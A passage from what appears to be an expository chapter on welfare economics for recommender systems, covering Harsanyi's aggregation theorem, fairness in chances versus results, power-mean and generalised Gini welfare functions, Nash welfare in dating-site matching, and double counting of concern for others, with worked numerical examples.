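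Even if a designer can compare both levels and differences of utility between people, some ways of weighing gains against losses are ruled out. Suppose the designer judges (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good, so that a gain of 4 to one person makes up for a loss of 2 to the other. Roberts points out that the designer must then also judge (10, 10) equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), because rescaling the numbers turns one comparison into the others. The gain must be twice the loss, however unequal the outcome becomes. A designer who objects more strongly as inequality grows needs further information, such as a zero point that means the same for everyone.

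Roberts also points out a gap in the usual account of difference comparisons. Suppose a change to the feed helps Ana more than it hurts either Ben or Cleo. This does not show whether Ben's and Cleo's losses together exceed Ana's gain. To find out, the designer has to compare these gains and losses with those from other possible changes, which independence treats as irrelevant. If the designer has only a ranking of gains and losses, applying independence strictly rules out any sum over three or more people and leaves only a rule that counts two people equally and ignores the rest.

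### How much comparison a designer needs

Sen argues that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting everyone's utilities on an exact common scale. In the job example, moving P from Ben to Ana raises her utility by 5 and lowers his by 4. This increases the total if one unit of Ben's utility is worth less than 1.25 units of Ana's. A designer who knows only that neither unit is worth more than twice the other therefore cannot tell whether the total rises. If Ben lost 1 instead of 4, the designer could tell that it rises, because it would fall only if one unit of his utility were worth more than five of hers.

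Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Sen also denies that interpersonal comparisons have to be about feelings. They can be about income, other resources, or what people are able to do with their lives. A platform could compare creators' earnings, for example, which it can observe more easily than their happiness. Ng defends comparing happiness itself in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If every such increase counts the same, utilities have a common unit. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that a person who perceives finer differences would then gain more welfare than others from the same improvement in circumstances. It takes a further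 judgement to decide whether such people really do gain more or the unit is flawed.

### Harsanyi's premises

Roberts's results say which rules make sense, given the comparisons a designer accepts. Harsanyi argued for the sum from a different starting point, the ranking of risky options. A *prospect* is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and every recommender policy gives rise to one. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem has three premises:

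1. Each individual's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory, so each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.
2. The social ranking of prospects, which here is the designer's, also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

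W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The framework that Stray and colleagues recommend already includes the second premise, since a designer who maximises expected social welfare obeys expected utility theory by construction. If the utilities come from people's choices between gambles, the designer must either use a weighted sum of them or sometimes override a unanimous preference.

A designer who maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off may reject a policy that everyone prefers. For example, one policy gives Ana and Ben a utility of 4 each for certain. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Both prefer the second policy, because each expects 5 from it. But the worse-off person always gets 0 under it, so the designer chooses the first.

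### The reasoning for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the theorem for two people, and a shortened version of their argument fits the job example. Write W(P, Q) for the social utility of Ana getting P and Ben getting Q, use 0 for no job, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two lotteries:

- Together: an even chance of (P, Q) or (0, 0).
- Apart: an even chance of (P, 0) or (0, Q).

In both lotteries Ana has a 50% chance of P and Ben has a 50% chance of Q. If each cares only about their own job, both are indifferent. By the third premise the lotteries are equally good socially, and by the second premise each is worth the average of its two outcomes:

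½W(P, Q) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(P, 0) + ½W(0, Q)

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(P, Q) = W(P, 0) + W(0, Q). The value of the pair is the value of Ana's part plus the value of Ben's part.

The last step is to connect each part with that person's own utilities. Ana is indifferent between getting Q for certain and an even chance of P or nothing, which is why her utilities for Q, P and nothing are 5, 10 and 0. If Ben gets nothing either way, he is indifferent too, so W(Q, 0) must be half of W(P, 0), just as 5 is half of 10. The same holds for any other job Ana might get, so her part of social utility is always a fixed multiple of her own utility, and that multiple is her weight. Repeating the step for Ben gives W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

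This version assumes that every combination of jobs is possible, including a job for Ana and none for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Other proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique. Those proofs also cover people who care about each other's outcomes.

### Weights and their sign

The theorem does not determine the weights. They may be zero or even negative, because the third premise concerns only cases where everyone is indifferent. For example, a designer who maximised Ana's utility minus Ben's would satisfy it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger premise that makes every weight positive: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is socially better.

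A weight is also meaningless without the scale it multiplies. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, every social ranking stays the same. A designer can therefore always choose scales that make every weight 1. So the claim "Harsanyi proved that we should add utilities without weights" is true but uninformative, because the choice of scales already determines how much each person's utilities count.

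Equal treatment requires a further premise, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this impartiality. It presupposes that welfare levels can be compared between people. Given impartiality, everyone's utility must be the same function of welfare, and the unweighted sum follows.

Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. He imagined a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes. Someone with an even chance of being Ana or Ben would expect a utility of 6 if Ana gets P and Ben gets Q, and 5.5 if they swap, so this observer would choose the policy with the higher total. The philosopher John Rawls later asked what people would choose without knowing their own position and arrived at a rule that favours the worst-off. Greaves, in *A reconsideration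 of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, traces the difference to Harsanyi's use of standard decision theory, whereas Rawls had the chooser focus on the worst case. Harsanyi's argument still requires interpersonal comparisons, since someone has to judge how much better or worse it is to be Ana with job P than Ben with job P.

### Do people obey expected utility theory?

Suppose Ben prefers Q for certain to an 80% chance of P, but prefers a 20% chance of P to a 25% chance of Q. Choices of this kind are common. If we set the utility of having no job to 0, the first choice requires Q's utility to be more than 80% of P's, and the second requires it to be less. No utility function can satisfy both, so Ben has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to add.

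Harsanyi's answer was to use the preferences people would have with full information and careful reasoning. This saves the premise, but the theorem then applies to those hypothetical preferences instead of people's actual ones. The designer must estimate what Ben would want on reflection, which raises the same difficulties as separating considered wishes from impulses, and Ben may not recognise the estimated preferences as his own.

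### Fair chances and fair results

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose a platform has one promoted slot and two equally deserving creators, Mina and Omar. Promotion is worth 1 to either of them and going without is worth 0. The platform can give the slot to Mina or toss a coin for it. The expected sum is 1 in both cases, yet the coin toss seems fairer because it gives Omar a chance.

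As it stands, expected utility theory cannot accommodate that judgement. If promoting Mina and promoting Omar are equally good, the theory implies that any lottery between them is exactly as good as either. This holds for every social welfare function that treats the two creators alike, not just the sum, provided the designer applies the function to each outcome and then takes the expected value.

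A designer can favour the coin toss by averaging first. Mina's and Omar's expected utilities are 1 and 0 if Mina gets the slot for certain, with a product of 0. With the coin toss they are 0.5 each, with a product of 0.25. The expected product is 0 in both cases, because somebody always ends up with nothing. A further policy, which promotes both creators or neither on the toss of a coin, separates fairness in chances from fairness in results:

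| Policy | Expected sum | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Mina | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between Mina and Omar | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between both and neither | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The product of expected utilities rewards equal chances, so it gives the two coin tosses the same score. The expected product rewards equal results, and it gives promoting Mina the same score as tossing a coin between the two creators. The expected sum does not depend on whether chances or results are equal.

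One could reply on Harsanyi's behalf that the outcomes are incompletely described. Losing a fair draw differs from being passed over without one, and if Omar cares about the difference, it belongs in his utility function. The coin toss then has the higher expected sum. This reply is good where creators resent being passed over. It is weaker where Omar never learns how the platform chose, because his utility would be the same either way and the unfairness would remain. A designer could still count the unfairness as part of the outcome, but the more freely one adds such features, the less the premises rule out.

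Averaging first also has a problem. Suppose the coin lands in Mina's favour. Giving her the slot now scores 0 on the product of expected utilities, while a fresh toss scores 0.25, so the designer should toss again, and keep tossing forever. The designer can stop by counting the earlier toss as Omar's chance. But then the choice depends on the history of the decision as well as the remaining prospects, which is close to what the defender of Harsanyi proposed.

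The problem is smaller for most recommendations than the single-slot example suggests. If the slot appears 10,000 times a day and the system tosses a coin each time, Mina and Omar have equal chances and also get nearly equal results, about 5,000 views each. Adding utilities can favor this split. If each creator's utility is the square root of their views, total utility is 100 when Mina gets all the views and about 141 when she and Omar share them equally. Diamond's objection is still strong for rare, indivisible prizes, such as a job or the top place on an annual list.

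### When unanimity is a poor guide

People who care about equal results also have reason to reject the third premise. The two-person derivation treated a lottery between (P, Q) and (0, 0) as no better than one between (P, 0) and (0, Q), because Ana and Ben face the same risks in both. But they always fare alike in the first lottery, while one of them always gets nothing in the second. Greaves cites this difference as a principled reason for anyone who values equality in itself to reject unanimity about prospects.

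Another argument is based on what the designer would do with full information. Ana and Ben both preferred the riskier policy, which gives one of them 10 and the other 0 on a coin flip, to the safe policy, which gives them 4 each. Under the riskier policy one of them is certain to get nothing, and a designer who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the safe policy if they knew who that would be. The designer knows this in advance, so it is odd that not knowing the name should change the choice. The reply is that both would have chosen the gamble for themselves, and overruling them for their own protection needs a justification. The disagreement is sharper when a policy affects many users. If a policy offers each of a million users a small benefit with a 1% risk of serious harm, every user might accept it, yet about 10,000 of them will almost certainly suffer the harm.

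The economist Philippe Mongin raised a different objection in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which targets agreement based on conflicting reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

A recommender could produce the same thing. Suppose two musicians each get a utility of 6 from the present feed, and the platform proposes a chart that gives the winner 10 and the loser 0. Each musician is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 9 and supports the change. But only one can win, so on any single estimate of the odds, their expected utilities under the chart add up to 10, compared with 12 under the present feed. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would oppose the chart.

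Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming *risk*, where everybody accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not carry over to *uncertainty*, where people form their own probabilities. In general, a social ranking cannot both respect unanimous preferences formed before outcomes are known and judge prospects by their outcomes with a consistent decision theory of its own.

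The usual remedy is to defer to people's tastes but not to their forecasts. The designer takes the utilities from the musicians, who know what an audience is worth to them, and the probabilities from one predictive model. A recommender that maximises expected welfare already works this way, and with shared probabilities the theorem applies again. However, the platform will sometimes reject a change that everyone affected supports because of its own forecast. That is hard to defend if the musicians have information the model lacks, or if the platform profits from the forecast it prefers.

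### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even if all three premises of Harsanyi's theorem hold, Sen and the economist John Weymark object that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, an outcome that gives two people 5 units of welfare each has a social utility of 4.47, while one that gives 10 to one person and 0 to the other has 3.16. The theorem still holds, but the resulting view gives priority to the worse-off, whereas classical utilitarianism would rank the two outcomes equally because their total welfare is the same.

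As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, Harsanyi's theorem still ties together attitudes to risk and to inequality, which look unrelated. People whose utility grows more slowly than their welfare are averse to risk in their own welfare. Given impartiality, the social ranking must then be just as averse to unequal welfare. If someone thinks this caution is reasonable for one person but that inequality between people does not matter, they have to reject one of the argument's premises.

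The objection matters in practice when people differ in caution. Suppose Ana and Ben would get the same welfare from each job, so there is no reason to favour either of them. We set the utility of having no job at 0 and of job P at 10 for both. Ana regards job Q as equivalent to a 50% chance of P, so its utility for her is 5. Ben dislikes gambling and would take Q over anything less than a 70% chance of P, so its utility for him is 7. The utilities add up to 17 if Ana gets P and Ben gets Q, and to 15 the other way round, so maximising the sum gives Ben the worse job because he is more cautious.

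Harsanyi did not see what other quantity Sen could have in mind. Sen answered that introspection gives us views about levels and differences of welfare, independently of gambles. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing in their usage fixed whether the difference was twice as large as some other difference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to saying that one warehouse box is "twice the size" of another, which could refer to its side, its surface or its volume. On this view, measuring welfare by choices between gambles makes an indefinite idea definite, and there was no true scale beforehand that the measure could misrepresent.

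Greaves's argument answers the charge that Harsanyi confused two known quantities, but it does not show that gambles are the best way to settle the meaning. One can also ask how many years in one condition are as good as a single year in another, or whether a move from bad to fair is worth as much as a move from fair to good. Each method relies on its own assumptions. Adding up years, for example, assumes that further years don't matter less as a life gets longer. The case of Ana and Ben shows that even if gambles fix each person's scale, someone still has to decide how to compare the scales.

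Recommender designers face a more basic difficulty, because their utilities usually come from ratings, surveys and predicted clicks, not from choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding numbers whose expected value matches how people rank risky prospects. Nobody has shown that click probabilities or five-star ratings have that property, so a designer who adds them up needs another argument for doing so. Versions of Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems exist for collaborative filtering, but they also depend on how the ratings are interpreted.

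## Total, product or worst-off: how the choice of welfare function changes recommendations

Since Harsanyi's argument does not settle which welfare function recommenders should use, many researchers have tried alternatives to the sum, usually because the sum does not depend on how welfare is distributed. These alternatives give more priority to people who are badly off, but they require different comparisons of welfare between people.

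### Three policies and three winners

Suppose a music service has three listeners and must choose one of three ranking policies, Hits, Mixed or Even, for all of them. Dana and Eli like chart music, while Fay likes folk.

| Policy | Utilities (Dana, Eli, Fay) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | (10, 10, 1) | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | (7, 7, 5) | 19 | 245 | 5 |
| Even | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 216 | 6 |

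Hits is best under the utilitarian sum. Mixed is best under *Nash social welfare*, which is the product of the utilities. Some papers use the geometric mean, the nth root of that product, which gives the same ranking. Even is best under the *maximin* rule, which ranks options only by their lowest utility.

In the move from Hits to Mixed, Dana and Eli each lose 3 and Fay gains 4, so the sum falls by 2. The product depends on proportional changes. Dana and Eli each keep 70% of their utility while Fay gets five times as much, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 is 2.45, so the product more than doubles. In the move from Mixed to Even, Dana and Eli each lose a seventh of their utility, and Fay's gain of a fifth is too small to offset this, so the product falls. The minimum rises at both steps because Fay gains at both.

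Maximin treats (6, 6, 6) and (6, 9, 9) as equally good. A refinement called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, then the next, and so on.

### Changing one listener's scale

Now suppose we multiply all of Fay's utilities by ten, as if her answers had come from a survey with a longer scale.

| Policy | Utilities (Dana, Eli, Fay) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
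| Hits | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | (7, 7, 50) | 64 | 2,450 | 7 |
| Even | (6, 6, 60) | 72 | 2,160 | 6 |

Nothing in Fay's life has changed, but the sum is now highest under Even and the minimum is highest under Hits. Both rankings have completely reversed. The sum's ranking reversed because each of Fay's gains now counts ten times as much, and the minimum's reversed because she no longer appears worse off than the others under any policy. The product's ranking is unchanged because every policy's score is ten times higher.

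A common remedy is to divide each person's utilities by the highest utility that person can get. This gives sums of 2.17 for Hits, 2.23 for Mixed and 2.20 for Even, so Mixed wins. Any of the three policies can therefore have the highest sum, depending on Fay's scale. Dividing by the maximum also assumes that everyone's best available outcome is equally good for them. This is an interpersonal comparison, and it is doubtful when some people have little at stake.

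The product does not require comparable units, but it depends on where each person's zero is. Adding 10 to all of Fay's original utilities makes the products 1,100 for Hits, 735 for Mixed and 576 for Even, so Hits wins. The same change would not affect the sum's ranking. Since the zero of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, a designer has to fix it before the product means anything. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the Nash social welfare function to Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), whose ranking does not change when utilities are rescaled or shifted. They measure each person's gain over a fixed bad outcome, so any constant added to Fay's utilities cancels out. On a dating site, having no matches is a natural choice for that outcome. The choice is less obvious for a music service, where the alternative might be silence or a rival app.

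The product also falls to zero if anyone has zero utility, however well everyone else does. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (Barman, Das and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding a constant to every utility before multiplying. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) raises any estimated utility below 1 to 1. These adjustments can change the result. If we add 100 to every utility in the original example, the product ranks Hits first, Mixed second and Even last, as the sum does. A large enough constant always makes the product agree with the sum, because it makes everyone look almost equally well off.

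Even with a well-chosen zero, small errors in utilities near it can change the product greatly. Estimating Fay's utility under Hits as 2 instead of 1 doubles that policy's product. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, describes the geometric mean as statistically unstable to estimate.

### From the sum to the minimum by degrees

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the *power means*:

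Mₚ = ( (u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For the original utilities it gives:

| p | Hits | Mixed | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.64 | 6.26 | 6.00 |
| −5 | 1.25 | 5.85 | 6.00 |
| −∞ | 1 | 5 | 6 |

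Hits gives the highest welfare when p is above about 0.65, Even when p is below about −3.1, and Mixed in between. A designer can choose p by deciding how much more a small gain should count when it goes to someone with half as much utility. That factor is 2^(1−p), which equals 1 for the sum (p = 1), 2 for the product (p = 0) and 64 for p = −5.

Cousins and others derive this family of power means from axioms. One axiom, *independence of unconcerned agents*, requires that someone who gets the same utility from two policies should not affect how the two rank. Another requires that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number should not change the ranking. Utilities must not be negative. Every power mean except the sum, the product and the minimum requires utilities to be measured with the same unit and zero for everyone. According to Roberts, a designer needs this extra information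 to object more strongly as inequality grows.

Barman and colleagues apply this family of welfare functions to search, treating sellers or product colours as the people. A colour's utility is the total relevance of the results in that colour. In their tests on Amazon products, the Nash rule returned shirts of various colours for "shirts" but only blue ones for "blue shirt". A fixed limit on results per colour would have excluded good matches from the second search. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, let the user choose the welfare function. Their software for allocating scarce resources, such as health workers' time, offers the sum, the product and the minimum as settings.

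### The sum and the minimum as moral rules

Apart from Harsanyi's theorem, the sum has moral appeal because it counts a benefit the same whoever receives it. Barman and colleagues object that the average can be high when one person has everything and the rest have nothing. Utilitarians can reply that well-measured utilities make this unlikely, because a tenth hour of music benefits a listener less than the first. That reply is weaker for a platform that adds up clicks, because it counts a user's tenth click as much as the first.

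It also does not help Fay. Her utilities already allow for diminishing returns, and maximizing the sum still means choosing Hits, because Mixed would lower Dana and Eli's combined utility by 6 and raise Fay's by only 4. A utilitarian accepts this result, but someone who thinks Fay has a stronger claim because she has so little will want a different rule.

The case for maximin is that if someone has to lose, the person with the least has the strongest complaint. But maximin accepts any loss to everyone else, provided they stay above the minimum, in return for the smallest gain to that person. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, used data on 13,000 Twitter users to simulate recommending people who were likely to follow each other. Lowering p from 1 to −5, which gives the worst-off strong priority but stops short of maximin, raised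 the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400. Total utility fell by about 66 units for each unit that the worst-off tenth gained.

The minimum is also hard to measure. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that a random sample may miss the worst-off person. A platform that surveys 1% of its users has a 99% chance of missing any given user, including the worst-off. A defender of maximin could answer both objections by prioritizing a larger group, such as the worst-off tenth, while still giving some weight to everyone else.

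### Weights by rank

A *generalised Gini function* does this by sorting the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplying each by a weight that never increases from one position to the next, and adding up the results. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, Hits scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 33, while Mixed and Even both score 36. They tie because Fay's gain of 1 from Mixed to Even counts three times, which offsets the other two people's losses of 1, counted twice and once. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the minimum. The rule uses both levels and differences of utility, so both must be comparable between people, but it does not need a meaningful zero.

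The name comes from the *Gini index*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Minimising the index can be harmful, because it is 0 for utilities of (1, 1, 1) as well as (6, 6, 6). Do and colleagues prove that in some systems that recommend people to each other, a heavy enough penalty on inequality drives everyone's utility to zero. Minimising the index is safer for creators' exposure, because the number of slots is fixed and any exposure one creator loses goes to others. In that case, it gives the same result as maximising a generalised Gini function.

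Do and colleagues proposed a weaker test for designers who cannot agree on weights. For each policy, the test adds up the utility of the worst-off person, then of the two worst-off, and so on. These running totals form a *generalised Lorenz curve*. The totals are 1, 11 and 21 for Hits, 5, 12 and 19 for Mixed, and 6, 12 and 18 for Even. A policy with utilities (9, 6, 3) has totals of 3, 9 and 18, so Even is at least as good at every point and better at two of them. The test therefore rejects (9, 6, 3), although Dana would prefer it to Even. It does not rank Hits, Mixed and Even, because each pair of curves crosses.

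For users and creators together, a policy passes if no other policy improves one group's curve without lowering the other's at some point. In *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, Do and Usunier (2022) prove that when rankings can be random, every policy that passes maximises some combination of generalised Gini functions for the two groups. Maximising sums of powers of the utilities cannot produce all of these policies. In tests on the listening histories of about 2,000 Last.fm users and film ratings by 15,000 MovieLens users, their method achieved better trade-offs between users' utility and equal exposure than earlier methods. They expected this because their method directly maximised the measures used in the evaluation.

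The designer still has to decide how much weight to give a creator's exposure relative to a listener's enjoyment. In both papers, the designer does this by setting a number λ between 0 and 1, which is one more interpersonal comparison.

Rank weights also violate independence of unconcerned agents. Suppose one policy gives two users 4 and 17, another gives them 8 and 10, and a third user gets the same from both. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst-off to best-off, the first policy wins by 66 to 64 if the third user has 20, but loses by 29 to 28 if the third user has 1. The choice then depends on someone it does not affect, which is odd. One could answer that being at the bottom matters in itself, and that the user with 4 is at the bottom only when the third user has 20.

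### Nash welfare on dating sites

The most detailed test of the product in recommendation is *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*. In a *reciprocal* system such as a dating site, a match requires both people to accept. The study calculates the probability of a match between two people as a product of four probabilities:

chance that i likes j × chance that j likes i × chance that i notices j × chance that j notices i

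The chance of noticing someone falls with their position k in the list, either as 1/k or more slowly as 1/log₂(k + 1). A person's utility is their expected number of matches, which is the sum of these probabilities over everyone on the other side.

One of the study's examples shows how maximising total matches can disadvantage someone. Suppose Kim and Lee are both certain to like Max. Max is certain to like Kim and has a 90% chance of liking Lee. Max always notices the first person on the list and notices the second person half the time.

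| Max's list | Kim | Lee | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim always first | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Each first half the time | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1.425 | 0.506 |

The total is highest when Kim is always first, so a small difference in popularity gives Kim more than twice as many matches as Lee. Lee then *envies* Kim, meaning that Lee would expect more matches if given Kim's places in other people's lists. The product is highest when they share first place equally. The study multiplies expected numbers of matches, so equal chances raise the product, as in the coin-toss case.

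The product's insensitivity to scale is a drawback here. If Max had only a 1% chance of liking Lee, maximizing the product would still divide the first place equally, because the lower chance merely rescales Lee's utilities. Max's expected matches would fall from about 1.0 to 0.76, and Lee would gain only 0.0025.

On a real site, each person's list affects many others, so the algorithm alternates between the two sides. It adjusts the lists that women see to raise the product of the men's utilities, then adjusts the lists that men see to raise the product of the women's, and repeats until little changes. At each step it divides the value of an extra match by the person's current expected number of matches, so a match counts twice as much for someone who expects one as for someone who expects two. The researchers prove that if both sides' lists are optimal in this sense, there is no envy when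 people notice only the first position in a list, and little envy with longer lists if everyone has enough similar rivals. The algorithm may miss the best overall solution because the problem has many local optima.

They tested it on simulated users with strong differences in popularity, on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, and on about 550 participants in a speed-dating experiment. For the real users, they estimated preferences from past decisions and simulated the matches. These are the results when attention falls slowly with rank:

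| Data | Objective | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Sum | 90.5 | 2,465 |
| Simulated | Product | 79.6 | 2 |
| Dating platform | Sum | 111.4 | 765 |
| Dating platform | Product | 90.4 | 45 |
| Speed dating | Sum | 160.0 | 8,460 |
| Speed dating | Power mean, p = 0.2 | 148.6 | 376 |
| Speed dating | Product | 132.0 | 35 |

Maximizing the product removed nearly all envy but reduced matches by 12% to 19%. When simulated users had no shared view of who was attractive, matches fell only from 136.4 to 136.0, since few people were competing for the same partners. In the speed-dating data, the compromise with p = 0.2 removed 96% of the envy and reduced matches by 7%.

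These comparisons may understate how many matches are lost by maximising the product. The speed-dating results came from a faster approximate algorithm, and a simple method that repeatedly pairs people off found 180.5 matches, more than the algorithm meant to maximise them. Maximising the product gave 27% fewer matches than this simple method. The benefit on the dating platform also looks smaller given that the 765 envious pairs were about 1% of all possible pairs. Equalising opportunities made matches less unequal, but popular people still had many more of them. The Gini index of matches on the platform fell from 0.52 to 0.38 for one sex and from 0.60 to 0.48 for the other.

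Yoji Tomita, who co-wrote the study, has since argued in *MODE* (Tomita, 2026) that spreading opportunities too widely gives some users worse lists for other people's benefit, as happens to Max. These users are likely to notice, because they can see their own lists but not how often they appear in others'. Tomita instead proposes giving each user the best list for them, taking everyone else's lists as given. The method estimates how much competition each user faces for each potential partner, re-ranks every list accordingly, and repeats.

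On dating data with 1,000 people on each side, this method produced over 10% more matches than the other methods that were fast enough to run. With 200 on each side, it produced slightly fewer matches than methods that maximise the total. A recommender can therefore reduce crowding around popular people without deliberately giving anyone a worse list. However, Tomita did not compare the method with the Nash method or count envious pairs, and the criterion gives no priority to people with few matches. Under this rule, Kim would always come first in Max's list.

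## Representing local and societal utilities

In the examples so far, each person cared only about their own job, music or matches. But people also care about what others get. A parent may want a child's feed to have no gambling adverts, and a reader may want other voters to be well informed. A designer who wants such concerns to influence recommendations has to include them in the welfare calculation.

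### Three places for concern about others

Suppose a news app has two readers, Gita and Hugo, who support opposing parties. It can give them separate feeds, each with stories from the reader's own side, or a shared feed with some stories in common. Each reader gets a local utility of 10 from the separate feeds and 9 from the shared feed.

The designer can put the concern *inside people's utilities*. If Gita and Hugo each value having news in common at 2, the shared feed wins 22 to 20. If they each value it at 0.5, the separate feeds win 20 to 19. This approach gives a concern only as much weight as people themselves give it, so the designer has to find out how much that is. With polarisation, the designer may also need to predict harms that readers do not foresee. Boutilier and colleagues accept that such harms could in principle be included in users' utilities, but think this would take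 a very sophisticated model of long-term effects.

They therefore favour a *separate term in the welfare function*, based on something easier to measure, such as how much the content seen by different groups overlaps:

W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − λD

Here xᵢ is person i's local utility, D measures how divided the feeds are, and λ is the weight the designer gives to that division. If D is 1 for the separate feeds and 0 for the shared feed, and λ is 5, the shared feed scores 18 and the separate feeds score 15. The designer has to decide which divisions matter. Boutilier and colleagues see no problem if one group listens to electro-house and another to indie folk, but are more concerned when large groups never encounter each other's views on politics or science.

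A designer who uses a penalty must also be willing to overrule users even when they all agree. If Gita and Hugo do not care about having news in common, both prefer the separate feeds and neither gets them. The penalty also conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that two prospects are equally good if every individual is indifferent between them, because two policies can give everyone the same utility and still differ in D. If division harms people who never use the app, a designer who accepts the premise can count them as stakeholders and add their utilities to the sum instead of using a penalty.

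The designer can also add *a stakeholder who represents a value*, such as a civic organisation or a software agent that votes for fairness. Suppose the new stakeholder assigns 5 to the shared feed and 0 to the separate feeds. If the designer adds up the utilities, this has the same effect as the penalty, and the shared feed again wins by 3. Under maximin, the new stakeholder has much more influence because its 0 is the lowest utility under the separate feeds. The shared feed would win even if it gave Gita and Hugo only 1 each.

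It is hard to say what would make that 0 correct. Ana's utility is difficult to compare with Ben's, but both have lives that can go well or badly, whereas a value has no life and the designer alone chooses its scale. The advantage of a human spokesperson is that others can question them and they can respond to new evidence, but the designer has to decide which values get one.

### Double counting

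Concern inside people's utilities has a side effect when the designer adds the utilities up. Let aᵢⱼ be how much person i cares about each unit of person j's local utility. Then

uᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ (summing over everyone except i)

To find the total, collect the terms that contain xⱼ. It appears once in j's own utility, and again, multiplied by aᵢⱼ, in the utility of each person i who cares about j. The total is therefore

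u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = Σⱼ (1 + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) xⱼ

where the inner sum runs over everyone except j. Each person's local utility has a weight of 1 plus all the concern that others have for them.

Suppose a promoted slot is worth 6 to Rosa and 10 to Sam. Rosa has fifty fans on the platform, each with a concern of 0.02 for her, while nobody else cares about Sam. Rosa's weight is 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2, so promoting her adds 12 to the total and promoting Sam adds 10. Concern affects the ranking of policies only when some people receive more of it than others, because equal concern for everyone would raise all the weights by the same amount.

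Whether this is a mistake depends on what kind of concern the fans have. If they enjoy Rosa's success, promoting her makes fifty other people happier, and a utilitarian who counts their enjoyment of her songs has no obvious reason to ignore this. If they only think she deserves the slot, giving it to her may not improve their own lives, and counting their opinion gives her extra votes. In either case, Sam counts for less because he is less popular.

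Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, derive these weights for groups that must choose together, such as a family picking a restaurant. In their example with four people, each person divides a total weight of 1 between their own enjoyment and that of others. Person 2 keeps only 0.2 and gives 0.7 to person 3. Since the others care little about person 2, person 2's tastes get a weight of 0.4, well below the average of 1. Under this version of the rule, people can lose influence over the result by caring about others.

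The weights change again if people care about each other's total utility, which already includes concern for others. Person 3 keeps 0.2 and gives 0.6 to person 4, so most of the concern that others have for person 3 passes on to person 4. Person 3's weight falls from 1.5 to 0.65, while person 4's rises from 1.4 to 2.36. Sometimes the equations have no unique solution. If two people care only about each other's utility, any two equal utilities solve the equations. Salehi-Abari and colleagues avoid this by requiring people to care at least somewhat about their own enjoyment.

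In their simulations, ignoring concern for others often led to worse group decisions. They had built that concern into the simulated people, so the simulations show how much it could matter, not how much real people have. To measure it, they suggest comparing people's choices alone with their choices in company. For example, someone may watch horror films alone but prefer an action film with friends. People mostly scroll through feeds alone, so engagement data probably reveal local utility better than concern for others. A platform that adds up engagement may therefore avoid double counting simply because it knows little about whom its users care about.

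### Hostile preferences

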